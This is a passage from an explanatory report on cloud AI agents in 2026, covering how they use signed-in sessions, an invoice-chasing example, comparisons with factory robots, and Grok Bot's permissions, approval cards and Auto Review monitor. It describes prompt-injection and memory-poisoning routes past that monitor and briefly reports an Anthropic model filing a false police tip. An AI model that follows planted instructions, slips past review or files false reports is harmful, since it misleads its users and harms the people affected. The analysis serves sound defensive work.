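# Software agents as workers: cloud agents that sign into websites, carry out long tasks and work with other bots

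## How a cloud agent does office work

A software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses an action, carries it out with software tools, sees the result and repeats this until it judges the task done. A cloud agent does this on a cloud computer, a virtual machine on the provider's servers with its own browser, files and programs, so it can keep working after the user shuts their laptop. In August and September 2026, SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI company), Meta and OpenAI each released a cloud agent to the public. By December, people were signing these agents in to their work accounts.

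Much of the office work these agents do is dull. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) picks out tasks that aren't hard but keep coming back, starting with checking which invoices are overdue. Chasing late payments is a useful example to follow because the agent has to get into a private account, work out who really owes money and write to people outside the company, and a mistake can lose the company a customer.

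### Observe, choose, act

A cloud agent works in a simple loop. In the version that OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes, the software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the text and images the model works from. The model writes out its reasoning about the next step, using this screenshot and earlier ones, and then names an action, such as clicking a spot on the screen, typing certain words or scrolling. The software performs that action with a virtual mouse and keyboard and takes a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model determines that the task is finished or that it needs the user.

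OpenAI trained the model on the buttons, menus and text fields that people see, so the agent can use a website even if its owner never built an interface for software.

Instead of pictures of the screen, an agent may receive the text, links and form fields of a page as the browser holds them, with their labels. Or it may use a connector, a ready-made link to an application that returns data directly, without going through the web page. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a visual browser, a text browser, connectors and a terminal (a window for typed commands) on one virtual computer, and the model chooses among them as it works.

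### Chasing the invoices

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small design firm asks an agent to find every invoice more than 30 days overdue, draft a reminder to each customer, and check with the bookkeeper before sending anything. The model has that instruction, any notes saved from earlier jobs, and a list of tools it may call. If the firm has connected its accounting software, the agent may never open the website. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices as a sample task on its help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, and says there that ChatGPT may use a connected app when the app can do the task directly.

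If there is no connector, the model calls the browser and gives it the address of the accounting site. By default, ChatGPT asks the user's permission before it visits a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT vet addresses itself or allow it to visit every site, though OpenAI advises against the second option.

The next screenshot shows a login page, and the agent pauses. A second model checks the sign-in request for phishing, and then the bookkeeper gets a form and enters a username, a password and perhaps a code from a phone. These go straight to the remote browser. The model doesn't receive the username or password, and OpenAI says it doesn't store them. The browser does keep the session, the signed-in state after a successful login.

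The screen now shows a table of invoices. From a screenshot, the model can read only the visible rows, and it has to scroll or click to see the rest. If it misses a small "next page" arrow, it will leave out debtors with no sign of an error. The page's structure gives the same rows as text, which removes the risk of misreading a blurry 3 as an 8. A connector would return each invoice as a record with a number, a customer, an amount and a due date. The fourth route is probably the best here. The agent clicks the site's export button, saves the list as a spreadsheet and runs a short command that subtracts each due date from today's date. The spreadsheet then stays on the cloud computer.

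Matching invoices to people takes more judgment. The accounts show that "Hartley & Sons Ltd." owes money. The mailbox has a message from Jo Hartley, who wrote last week that the payment had gone out, and several from Hartley Interiors, which is a different customer. The model can search for these messages and read them through a connector to the mailbox. Nobody wrote a rule for this case, so the model has to decide whether to drop Hartley & Sons from the list, look for the payment or ask the bookkeeper.

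An always-on agent can keep its conclusions in a memory, a set of notes that the software saves and puts back into the model's context on later jobs. A note such as "Hartley & Sons pay at the end of the month, write to Jo" will save time next month if it's correct, but the software will also bring it back if it's wrong.

Then the agent drafts the reminders and stops for approval, which means a person must allow the proposed action before the agent takes it. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) illustrates one form of this, a card showing a finished email with one button to send it and another to discard it. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes a real case similar to the invented one here. An early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before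 sending it.

The bookkeeper approving the email can see that it is polite and correctly addressed, but the card doesn't show whether Hartley has already paid. Most of the mistakes an agent can make on this job happen earlier, during the reading and matching, and a person who checks only the draft will miss them.

After the emails are sent, the spreadsheet, notes and signed-in session stay on the cloud computer. The bookkeeper can then add "do this every Monday," and nobody has to type a password next Monday. If the session has expired by then, the agent pauses at the login page. That pause may be going away. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that, as of December 2, 2026, OpenAI's agents can sign in through a password manager.

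### Why a session needs no password

A website checks a password once, at login, so that users don't have to enter it again at every click. The web's basic protocol treats each page request as a new one, so the site needs another way to recognize someone who has already logged in. After the login, it generates a long random string, stores it with the user's name and gives the browser a copy in a small file called a cookie. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, and the site looks up the string to find the user's name and open the account.

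After login, a site checks the session cookie instead of the password, and usually instead of the code from the phone too. Some sites add further checks, such as asking for the password or code again before a payment. Otherwise, anyone who holds the cookie can use the account, whether the bookkeeper, an agent or a thief, until the session expires or someone ends it.

OpenAI's assurance about passwords is therefore useful but incomplete, because the session alone lets the agent do nearly anything the user could in a signed-in account. When OpenAI added the sign-in form on August 25, 2026, Notebookcheck pointed out that the session is separate from the password and is stored on a computer at OpenAI. The user can end the session by clearing the site's data in the cloud browser's settings. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the cloud browser as isolated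 from the browser on the user's own machine, including its open tabs, cookies and saved passwords. The cloud browser can therefore reach only the accounts that the user has signed in to through it.

A token is also a string that opens an account, but software uses it through a programming interface, and it carries only the permissions it was issued with. The firm could issue one that lets the agent read invoices but not edit them or change their bank details. The accounting application would then reject a forbidden request even if the model sent one. Connectors commonly use tokens. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent's connectors could only look things up, for example to summarize an inbox or find a free hour. For the agent to act on a site, the user still had to log in through the browser.

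By September 2026 OpenAI had combined the two methods. *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that a website can offer functions, such as updating a shopping cart, which the agent calls directly instead of finding and clicking a button. The calls are structured, like a connector's, but they run in the user's signed-in session. OpenAI warns that these tools may expose functions the page doesn't show. They also carry a risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page, email or file to make an agent follow it instead of the user's instructions.

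On any site the agent uses through the bookkeeper's login, the records will show the bookkeeper as the user. Lorica makes this point about company audit logs, the stored records of who did what, which attribute the agent's work to the employee.

### Chatbots and scripts

A chatbot takes in text and gives back text, so if the bookkeeper pasted in the list of debtors, the chatbot would write good reminders, and the bookkeeper would then copy each one into an email. SpaceXAI's designers describe the usual chat product as a session that the user operates and that ends when the conversation stops. Their own agents can also start on a schedule, after an event such as a new message in a channel, or when another agent passes them something, so a reminder might go into the drafts folder on a morning when nobody has asked for one.

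Older office software is a closer comparison. Long before language models, companies automated jobs like this one with scripts that repeat fixed steps, such as opening a web address, clicking a button at a set position, and copying column four into another document. This is called robotic process automation. A script is fast and cheap and does the same thing every time. But if the accounting site moves the due date to column five, the script stops or, worse, copies the wrong column. An agent looks for the due date afresh on each run, and OpenAI described the ability to adapt to unexpected changes as one of the main attractions of its 2025 model.

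The drawback is that the agent may not do the same thing twice. OpenAI's trials from January 2025 included a search for a London concert hall to hire for a day. The agent succeeded in 8 out of 10 attempts when the request spelled out the hours and suggested using the site's filters, but in only 3 when the request was vaguer. Models have improved enormously since then, so these figures are out of date, but a script doesn't depend on how a request is phrased.

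It makes sense to combine these methods. Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, recommends a ready-made plugin where one exists, the browser for visual work, and normal code for jobs with fixed rules. For example, an agent should use code to subtract two dates, but not to read Jo Hartley's explanation.

### From Operator to agents that stay on

The first widely noticed product of this type was Operator, which OpenAI released to Pro subscribers in the United States on January 23, 2025. It had its own remote browser and few other tools, and the user had to stay close by. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it handed control to the user for logins and payment details, asked before sending an email, required supervision on email and financial sites, and declined banking transactions. It could have helped a bookkeeper with invoices under the bookkeeper's supervision.

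ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on July 17, 2025, adding a terminal, a text browser, connectors and the option to repeat a finished task on a schedule. It still could not learn about customers from one week to the next, because OpenAI launched it with memory switched off, according to the entry *ChatGPT Agent* in the AI Agent Index, a catalog at MIT.

Google added a similar clicking agent to Chrome, an ordinary web browser, on January 28, 2026. The agent opens websites and does errands such as comparing flight prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

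The idea of an always-on agent came from a different direction. OpenClaw, which spread in early 2026, is a self-hosted agent that users install on a machine they run themselves, leave running and connect to their own accounts. This suits people who like maintaining software. Quanta Bits (2026), a newsletter, traces the commercial always-on agents of that summer back to OpenClaw. With these agents, the provider supplies and runs the machine. SpaceXAI released Grok Bot on August 11. Tsai (2026) collected reactions to it in *Grok Bot*, including Dare Obasanjo's comment that, from what people were saying, it sounded as if the product had made OpenClaw work for the masses.

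OpenAI was moving in the same direction more gradually. In July 2026, its cloud browser still could not sign in to websites, and a task ended if it reached a login page, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The August change removed that restriction. Meta's Muse followed on September 8. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI released dots on September 29. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) groups dots with OpenClaw, Grok Bot and Muse as agents that retain context and keep working over time.

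In mid-November, OpenAI turned dots on by default for its Enterprise customers and let administrators opt out. By December 2, dots were available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

### What companies say they hand over

Most accounts of agents at work come from the companies that sell them and describe how those companies' own staff use them. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes a sales agent that updates customer records from call transcripts and drafts follow-ups, and an operations agent that finds seats for new hires and processes invoices from Gmail. An engineering agent reproduces a bug, files the ticket and hands the repair to another agent. Riley reports that, at the launch of dots, OpenAI said its agents start investigating when someone posts a bug in Slack and turn new designs into working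 apps. OpenAI had also tested agents on procurement and invoice processing. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced OpenAI Presence as a way for companies to deploy customer service agents that answer questions, resolve issues and escalate.

It's believable that the agents do these jobs, but it's harder to say how well. The launch accounts describe types of work without giving error rates, and they rarely mention how much checking the staff still do. One exception is SpaceXAI's quote from a salesperson who reports being two to three times more efficient "because it does it without me verifying and reviewing."

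## How software agents differ from robots

Robot makers publish better figures than companies that sell office agents, partly because factories already count their parts. One deployment at a car plant has enough figures to compare the robot with the agent that chases invoices. The robot could damage only what it could physically reach, while an office agent can do damage in any system its accounts can access.

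### A humanoid at a BMW plant

In 2025 Figure 02, a humanoid robot made by the company Figure, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It picked sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a frame that held them while other robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports an 11-month deployment with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots were used.

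The 11 months include a lot of preparation. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of working days. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a single robot had only practiced the task, outside production hours. But in February, Figure's chief executive had described a "fleet" already doing "end-to-end operations."

The job required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, and the robot had to place parts to within 5 millimeters. Figure aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. It doesn't report whether the robot met these targets, but it mentions "every intervention logged," so there were presumably some interventions. It names the forearm as the part that failed most.

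The published totals suggest a rough average of one cycle per 150 seconds of running time, since 90,000 parts at three per cycle is 30,000 cycles. That's much slower than the 84-second target, but the running time may include waiting for the line, so the robot could still have hit the target whenever it had work to do.

BMW was satisfied enough to continue, and in June 2026 Torka announced in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the newer Figure 03 would start sorting mixed parts into a trolley at the same plant. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a first demonstration and gives no output numbers.

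Other companies have published success rates. Xiaomi's humanoids reached 98% at a nut-fitting station, one percentage point below people, and 90% on a sorting job, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, moved about 25,000 plastic bins at a parts supplier with roughly 98% "operational accuracy." If the other 2% were failed moves, someone had to deal with about 500 bins.

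### Starting work and adding a second worker

A robot needs hardware and a suitable site. At BMW, the fixture stood in a contained work cell. Earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers, and an Agility executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) concedes that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. The robot also has to learn the job. Agility's chairman told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that before modern AI, a skilled engineer needed many months to develop each new application. *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (Shelton, 2026) adds that AI can shorten this dramatically. Sellers found in a company filing that just trying Digit out costs an employer about $500,000.

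Robots do much worse in places that haven't been prepared for them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's data on human behavior completed only 9%, so progress has been fast, but 56% would still be too low for an assembly line.

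The bookkeeper can give the invoice agent an account in a minute by signing in. Nobody has to rebuild the accounting site, because the agent can use it as it was designed for people. Makers of humanoid robots say the same about factories. It takes longer to decide what the agent may access or change, and to tell it things that everyone in the office already knows, such as that Hartley Interiors and Hartley & Sons are different customers.

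The gap between robots and software agents widens when a firm adds a second worker. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that the newest Digit robot costs about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or about $127,000 in the first year. A customer can instead buy the robot for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and about $36,000 a year for software and upkeep. When a firm adds a second office agent, the provider starts another virtual machine and the firm pays for the extra use.

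This also affects how quickly each kind of worker can spread. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only around 30% of them went into real-world work, according to figures Sellers cites from the research firm IDC. Gartner, another research firm, expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. By contrast, OpenAI made its dots available to its Enterprise customers in November by changing a default setting.

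A second agent isn't always useful, though. If two agents work from the same mailbox with no information about each other, customers may get the same reminder twice.

Speed is harder to compare. The weight of the parts and the pace of the line limit how fast a robot works. An agent that clicks through web pages must process a new screenshot at every step, so a practiced bookkeeper may well be quicker. But with a connector to the mailbox, the same agent could send a hundred reminders in the time the robot takes to load one set of panels.

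### How far a mistake can go

Engineers can estimate in advance how much harm a robot can do. The new Digit 5, for example, lifts about 50 pounds, and if it drops a bin, it may break the contents or injure someone nearby. O'Brien (2026), in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, notes that earlier industrial robots are typically so large and fast that companies must fence them off from workers. These fences protect workers even if a robot's software makes a bad choice.

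Permissions have to restrict an office agent the way a fence restricts a robot. A read-only token does this because it blocks changes regardless of the model's output. In a signed-in session, the agent can do whatever the account allows, and a bookkeeper's account at a small firm may allow paying suppliers and deleting records.

People can reverse only some of the mistakes that robots and software agents make. A worker can straighten a panel that a robot has misplaced, but can't undo a crushed hand. The bookkeeper can delete a bad draft and may be able to restore an earlier version of a spreadsheet. Once a reminder has reached Jo Hartley, who has already paid, the firm can only apologize. A bank may recover a mistaken payment if someone reports it in time, but nobody can recover a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

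### Stopping a robot and stopping an agent

Agility's two-legged robot Digit, as upgraded in 2025, has one emergency stop on its body and another on a wireless handheld controller, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). It also has a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while they slow the robot down and only then cuts the power, according to the company's announcement on Business Wire. A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance and may fall on someone if the power is cut immediately.

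Stopping an office agent takes at least two steps. Shutting down the cloud computer stops the loop of screenshots and clicks. But the session at the accounting site can outlast the computer, so the bookkeeper also has to sign out of every session at each site and revoke any tokens the firm has issued. In any product, including Grok Bot, shutting down the computer doesn't recall a sent email or cancel a payment that a bank has already accepted.

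An agent's mistakes can also be harder to notice than a robot's. A robot that misses its fixture drops metal on the factory floor in the middle of a shift, when people are there to notice. If an agent emails the wrong Hartley at six on a Monday morning, the email looks normal, and the bookkeeper may not find out until the customer complains.

### Which safety rules apply

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, took in an earlier document that limits the force and pressure of contact with people, according to the website Humanoid Liability. The standard is written for robots that stay where the factory installed them, so it leaves out humanoids that walk. The British standards body, BSI, explained the need for a new standard by saying that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks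 (ISO 3691-4) excludes machines that must actively balance, and that the one for personal care robots (ISO 13482) doesn't apply in factories.

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, which it still listed as a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version as under way since January 2026. China already has a complete national standard for humanoids, according to Robot Today.

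ISO is also revising the 2014 personal care standard. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the proposed update lists hazards without setting limits or proposing test methods.

In the European Union, robot makers also have to comply with machinery law, whether or not ISO has finished a standard for their type of robot. On January 20, 2027, the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive. Under the new rules, an outside body must assess a machine if its safety functions rely on machine learning that can change the machine's behavior.

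These rules don't cover a program that reads invoices, because it has no moving parts, so a firm can put an agent on that job without any safety certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard from 2023, an auditor can certify how a company manages its AI systems, but that is weak evidence of how a particular agent behaves. AIUC-1, another voluntary standard, which an AI insurance startup launched in 2025, includes tests of the agent itself. Neither has an equivalent of the force limit for a robot arm, such as a maximum permitted rate of wrong payments.

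### Does the lack of a body make an agent safer?

Software agents are safer than robots in that they can't injure anyone by direct physical force. But plenty of harm in ordinary business comes from payments, orders and messages, and an agent with the right accounts can send all of these. It can also cause physical events through other people. If it books a courier, a courier drives somewhere. In July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website, and police sometimes act on tips by going to someone's door.

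An agent can also repeat an error quickly. If a robot does 24 cycles an hour, the average pace at Spartanburg, and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes a mistake about every four hours, and a worker can step in after the first one. If an accounting practice uses one agent for 50 client firms and the agent reads the invoice date as the due date, it could send wrong reminders to the customers of all 50 before anyone in the office opens a reply.

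Robots partly share this problem, since many of them can run the same faulty software. They can also have the same security problems as other networked computers. Shelton, whose company competes with Chinese manufacturers, told the senators that researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid priced at less than $20,000 that let an outsider take it over remotely. Still, each robot has to carry out its mistakes physically, one at a time and in one place.

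The best argument for software agents is that digital actions are easier to log, rehearse and hold back than physical ones. Software can store every click and message in full, but the log will name the wrong actor if an agent uses someone else's login.

Robot makers also test their software in simulation. NVIDIA describes how Agility runs Digit's control software in two physics simulators, because the differences between them expose faults before the software reaches a real robot. An accounting practice can do better than a simulation by copying its actual invoices, disconnecting the outgoing mail and letting the agent work through the whole list. The copy will contain the same awkward names and missing dates as the original, but it won't include later events, such as a phone call from an angry customer.

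The clearest advantage software agents have over robots is that their actions can be held until a person approves them. An email can sit in the drafts folder overnight without harm, but nobody could approve each movement of a robot that has to place a part in two seconds.

A software agent is probably safer than a two-legged robot carrying 50 pounds past staff if the firm gives the agent a read-only token, tests it on copied accounts and holds every email for approval. Lacking a body doesn't make the agent much safer if the firm signs it in to everything and lets it send emails every Monday without approval.

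## Grok Bot: several bots sharing one computer and one person's accounts

With Grok Bot, signing one agent in to a website signs in all of that user's agents. SpaceXAI moved the product from beta to version 1.0 on November 2, 2026, according to *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (SpaceXSI, 2026). SpaceXSI is a newer name for SpaceXAI, which still publishes the product's documentation under its old name, xAI. Cursor, a coding-software company that joined SpaceXAI in August, runs the servers. The documentation, most of it last updated in November, is detailed enough to work out what an invoice bot could access, and in places it is franker than the company's announcements.

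### Named bots on a shared computer

A user creates a bot by naming it, then gives it a job in the first message. The bookkeeper might have one called Invoices and another called Payroll. Each has its own conversation and memory, though all the bots share a few facts, such as the user's time zone. xAI's *Create and manage Bots* explains that a bot decides what to remember without asking first. No screen lists what a personal bot has saved, so the user has to ask it.

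After a job goes well, the user can save the method as a skill, a set of instructions that any of the user's bots can follow. A routine sets when one bot does the work. For example, finding overdue invoices would be a skill, and doing it every Monday at six would be a routine.

SpaceXAI's designers gave each bot its own memory because a legal bot may need the history of a dispute, while a finance bot needs years of financial records. They attached tools to the user's account because many bots need to browse or send email. Separate memory keeps each bot's context relevant to its job, but it doesn't limit what the bot can open.

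All of a user's bots work on one cloud computer. They share its files, its browser cookies and any credentials saved for command-line programs, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*. Each bot has its own screen, so several can click through websites at once. But if the bookkeeper signs in to the payroll site for the Payroll bot, the Invoices bot can use that session too. Every bot on the account can also use its connectors.

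xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* therefore warns users: "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." A security boundary is a limit that software enforces whatever the program inside it tries to do. Grok Bot has one between users, because each user's virtual machine has its own kernel and memory. Between Payroll and Invoices there are only the different jobs the bookkeeper described to them. If a customer's email contains a prompt injection and Invoices follows it, the payroll session is within reach.

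Bots can also message each other to hand over work. No setting prevents this, so a user who wants it to stop has to tell the bots not to do it, according to xAI's *Message and collaborate*. A firm that needs a real boundary between two jobs must give one of them its own Cursor user, with a separate computer and credentials, as xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* advises.

The company's announcements contradict each other on this point. The August launch post said bots share a computer. The designers' post on September 3 said each bot has its own, and so did xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), which was written for the customers most likely to care about the difference. A manager who read only the September posts could reasonably conclude that Payroll and Invoices were isolated from each other.

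### Acting as the bookkeeper

A bot acts as the signed-in member and has no identity of its own. It posts through the Slack connector under the bookkeeper's name. The Gmail connector lets it search and read the whole mailbox, write drafts and send them.

The tokens for these connectors stay on Cursor's servers. When a bot requests an action, the server uses the token to carry it out and returns only the result. The bot therefore can't paste a token into an email or leave it in a shared file, but it can still do everything the token allows.

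Grok Bot's password handling changed in the autumn. As of October 25, according to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, the bot handed the computer to its user for login, two-factor and payment steps. In the November 23 revision, the bot interrupts the user less often. It first tries a login the user has saved in a store called Vault, then a connected password manager, and only then asks the user to fill in a form. In all three cases, the software enters the password without showing it to the model. The user still has to take over for steps that a form can't handle, such as a passkey or the company's single sign-on.

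Payment cards get weaker protection. In the Grok Bot app, the model can see the number and security code of a card saved in Vault, and the bot can use that card at checkout without approval for each purchase. xAI advises anyone who wants to approve every payment not to save the card.

The bot can now also read emailed one-time codes from a connected Gmail or Outlook account. In October, an expired session would have stopped the invoice bot until the bookkeeper signed in again. With a saved login and a connected mailbox, it may now get back in by itself at six on a Monday morning. That's convenient, but an emailed code no longer shows that a person is present, and the bookkeeper loses one of their few chances to notice the bot working.

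### Approvals and Auto Review

SpaceXAI's designers tried several layouts for showing the bot's computer and found that displaying it more prominently encouraged people to supervise more. They chose a small status icon that users can open to see a preview. So most users probably won't watch the work, and oversight depends heavily on which actions the bot stops to ask about.

When a bot needs permission, it shows a card with the proposed action and its details. "Allow once" permits that action. "Always allow" also saves a rule that lets the bot take similar actions without asking. After "Deny," the bot doesn't try the action again until the user sends another message. xAI recommends "Allow once" for anything that touches accounts, money or shared resources.

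If a routine raised the card, the card expires after 30 minutes and the bot doesn't take the action. This is safe, but a card that a Monday job raises at 6:00 a.m. expires at 6:30, before anyone is in the office. An expired card may still offer "Always allow" for next time, and a bookkeeper who finds one every Monday will be tempted to press it.

Auto Review decides which actions need a card. A second model checks commands, connector calls, clicks on the computer, changes to routines and work handed to other agents. It considers what the user asked for and doesn't treat text in an email or web page as a request from the user. Most actions pass without a card. The documentation gives no error rate. The section on Claude Code discusses how well such reviews work.

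According to xAI, Auto Review doesn't check memory writes or most settings changes. Suppose a forged email tells the invoice bot that Hartley & Sons has a new billing contact, and the bot saves the new address. Auto Review wouldn't check that change to the bot's memory. It would check the reminder that the bot later sends to that address, but by then the reminder may look like ordinary work.

The user can also turn off Auto Review, and the bot then runs actions without checking them first. By default, bots draft outgoing email and Slack messages for review, but a separate setting lets the user turn off drafts for a particular bot, which then sends messages directly. If the bookkeeper turns off both, the bot can email customers from the bookkeeper's Gmail account without a person or a second model checking the messages first.

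### Controls that need an Enterprise plan

On the Teams plan, which companies buy without going through a salesperson, every member has Grok Bot by default and the administrator has no switch to turn it off. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* reserves these settings for Enterprise customers:

| Enterprise-only setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Organization-wide switch | Turns Grok Bot on or off, with access by group | Off until an administrator enables it |
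| Network Controls | Limits which sites the bots' computers can reach | All sites allowed |
| Enforce Auto-review | Stops members from switching Auto Review off | Off |
| Action Recording | Keeps a record of what bots did | Off |
| Allow Sudo | Lets bots run commands with full control of their computer | On |
| Data retention limits | Delete old bots, computers or messages automatically | Off |

Only Enterprise customers get audit logs, which cover administrative events such as the creation of a bot or a routine. Only they can set review rules for the whole team or terminate a member's computer from the dashboard. Since October, they have been able to use their own security server to check each request to the model, a feature still in beta.

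The network default matters most if an attacker persuades a bot to upload something. Without a policy, the firm's computers will connect to an unfamiliar site. A list of permitted sites would block that connection whatever the model had decided, but a firm on the Teams plan can't set such a list.

Even an Enterprise list doesn't cover connectors until an administrator turns on a second setting, because connectors run from Cursor's servers. Blocking a connector doesn't block the service's website. A newer option blocks up to 50 named sites and leaves the rest of the web open, but xAI describes it as best effort because requests to a numerical IP address still get through.

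Action Recording logs each tool the bot called, how the call ended and who or what allowed it, and Cursor keeps these records for 90 days. The records omit the text of messages, and for work on the screen they include the number of actions but not the clicks or typing. A firm could tell that the bot sent something at 6:04, but it would have to check the sent-mail folder to see what the bot sent. In October, xAI also described an optional export of the text of prompts and replies, but the November revision of its security page no longer lists it.

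Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make the customer responsible for configuring the available permissions and approval requirements. However, a small firm can't buy several of the most useful controls without moving to a larger plan.

### What the invoice bot could reach

Suppose the design firm is on the Teams plan. The bookkeeper has signed in to the accounting site, connected Gmail and Slack, and used other bots for payroll and supplier orders. The task is to find overdue invoices and draft reminders.

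The invoice bot could read every message in the bookkeeper's mailbox, including any about salaries. It could open the payroll site, read files that other bots had saved and post in Slack as the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper's accounting login allows payments to suppliers, the bot could make them. It could send data to any website. By default, it would have to ask before running a command on the bookkeeper's own laptop.

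Auto Review would probably stop a payment unrelated to the request, but the bookkeeper shouldn't have to rely on that. xAI suggests stating in the request what the bot may change and where it must stop, and calls this "the strongest boundary." The advice is good, but that description is inaccurate because an instruction works only if the model follows it.

The most useful change is therefore to sign the bot in to the accounting application with an account that can only view invoices, if the application allows limited accounts. The same restriction applies through a connector, which can do only what its account can do. Both xAI and Copes recommend dedicated accounts with limited permissions. Copes adds that such an account limits the damage inside one service, but the bots still share everything else on the computer. So the bookkeeper also needs to sign out of payroll when the payroll work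 is done, or move the invoice job to its own Cursor user.

Email access is harder to limit because the Gmail connector covers the whole mailbox. A separate billing mailbox would keep the salary messages out of reach. Alternatively, the bots could use the address that Grok Bot can give them at mail.grokbot.com, which is off by default for teams. Anything a routine writes from that address waits until the user presses Send, and this can't be turned off. First-contact emails from the address include an unsubscribe link, and the bot stops writing to anyone who uses it. A firm chasing debts may not want to let its debtors opt out.

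If the firm were an Enterprise customer, it could also restrict the computer to the accounting site and a few others. That would block an upload to a stranger's website, but the bot could still email the customer list to a stranger through Gmail. The firm would therefore still want a rule requiring the bot to ask before sending any external email.

When the company's own support staff first connected Grok Bot to their ticketing system, they restricted it to internal notes and required human approval for every change (SpaceXSI, 2026). They could then compare its proposals with what they would have done. The bookkeeper could do the same for a month by having the bot produce only a list of debtors and checking it against the accounts.

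### Deleting the bot and ending the computer

If the bot starts writing to the wrong customers, sending it "Stop now" ends the current work. Deleting the bot removes its routines, so nothing will run next Monday, but the files and signed-in sessions can remain on the shared computer, where the other bots can use them.

Deletion also erases the bot's conversations and memory. For a firm without Action Recording, those conversations may be the best record of what the bot did. The bookkeeper would do better to pause the routine, sign out of the websites and keep the bot until someone has read through its work. Hiding the bot from the sidebar doesn't stop its routines.

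An Enterprise administrator can terminate the whole computer, which stops every bot running on it. But the bots keep their access to the member's accounts, because very little of it depends on that particular machine. Cursor keeps the disk that holds the browser's cookies, and the member's next session starts a new computer with the same disk. Some sign-ins may be lost, but a firm can't count on that. The connector tokens are stored on Cursor's servers, not on the computer. The member also still has permission to use Grok Bot, so their next request can start the bots again.

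An administrator can also delete the computer and its stored files, but xAI says this doesn't remove access. To do that, the administrator has to remove the member from the team, or turn off Grok Bot for the member's group, and then revoke the member's sessions through the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their work applications. If a small firm has no such service, someone has to sign out of each site and cancel each connector separately.

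### Whose name is on the record

xAI presents the borrowed identity as a security feature. A bot can never have more access than the person it belongs to, and every action is attributable to a named member. The company also doesn't have to create, renew and audit a separate set of accounts for software. This is a real advantage. When the bookkeeper leaves, the firm closes one person's accounts, and no forgotten bot account stays open with access to the books.

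But the first part of the argument sets an upper limit on access, and that limit is far too high for most jobs. Listing overdue invoices, for example, requires much less access than a bookkeeper has.

Attribution is a bigger problem, because the accounting log records the bots' work under the bookkeeper's name. If it shows that a due date was changed at 6:04, neither the bookkeeper nor the firm can prove from that log whether the bookkeeper or a bot changed it.

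Grok Bot's computers normally connect through a shared set of internet addresses, which xAI says customers can treat as identifying Grok Bot traffic. If the accounting site records the address behind each change, the firm can tell the person's changes from the bots', though it can't tell which bot made a change. This doesn't work if the bookkeeper routes the bots' traffic through a desktop computer, which Grok Bot allows by default.

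Bots shared by a team make attribution harder still. An administrator can let a Team Bot's managers share their own logins with it, and everyone who uses the bot then acts through a manager's account. A junior colleague could ask for a change that their own account doesn't permit, and the log would name the manager. xAI leaves this setting off by default and recommends keeping it off unless a bot needs it. Connectors that the team manages centrally can use a service account, which belongs to software rather than to an employee. The log would then show that software made the change, but not who asked for it.

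## OpenAI's dots and specialist agents: borrowed accounts or accounts of their own

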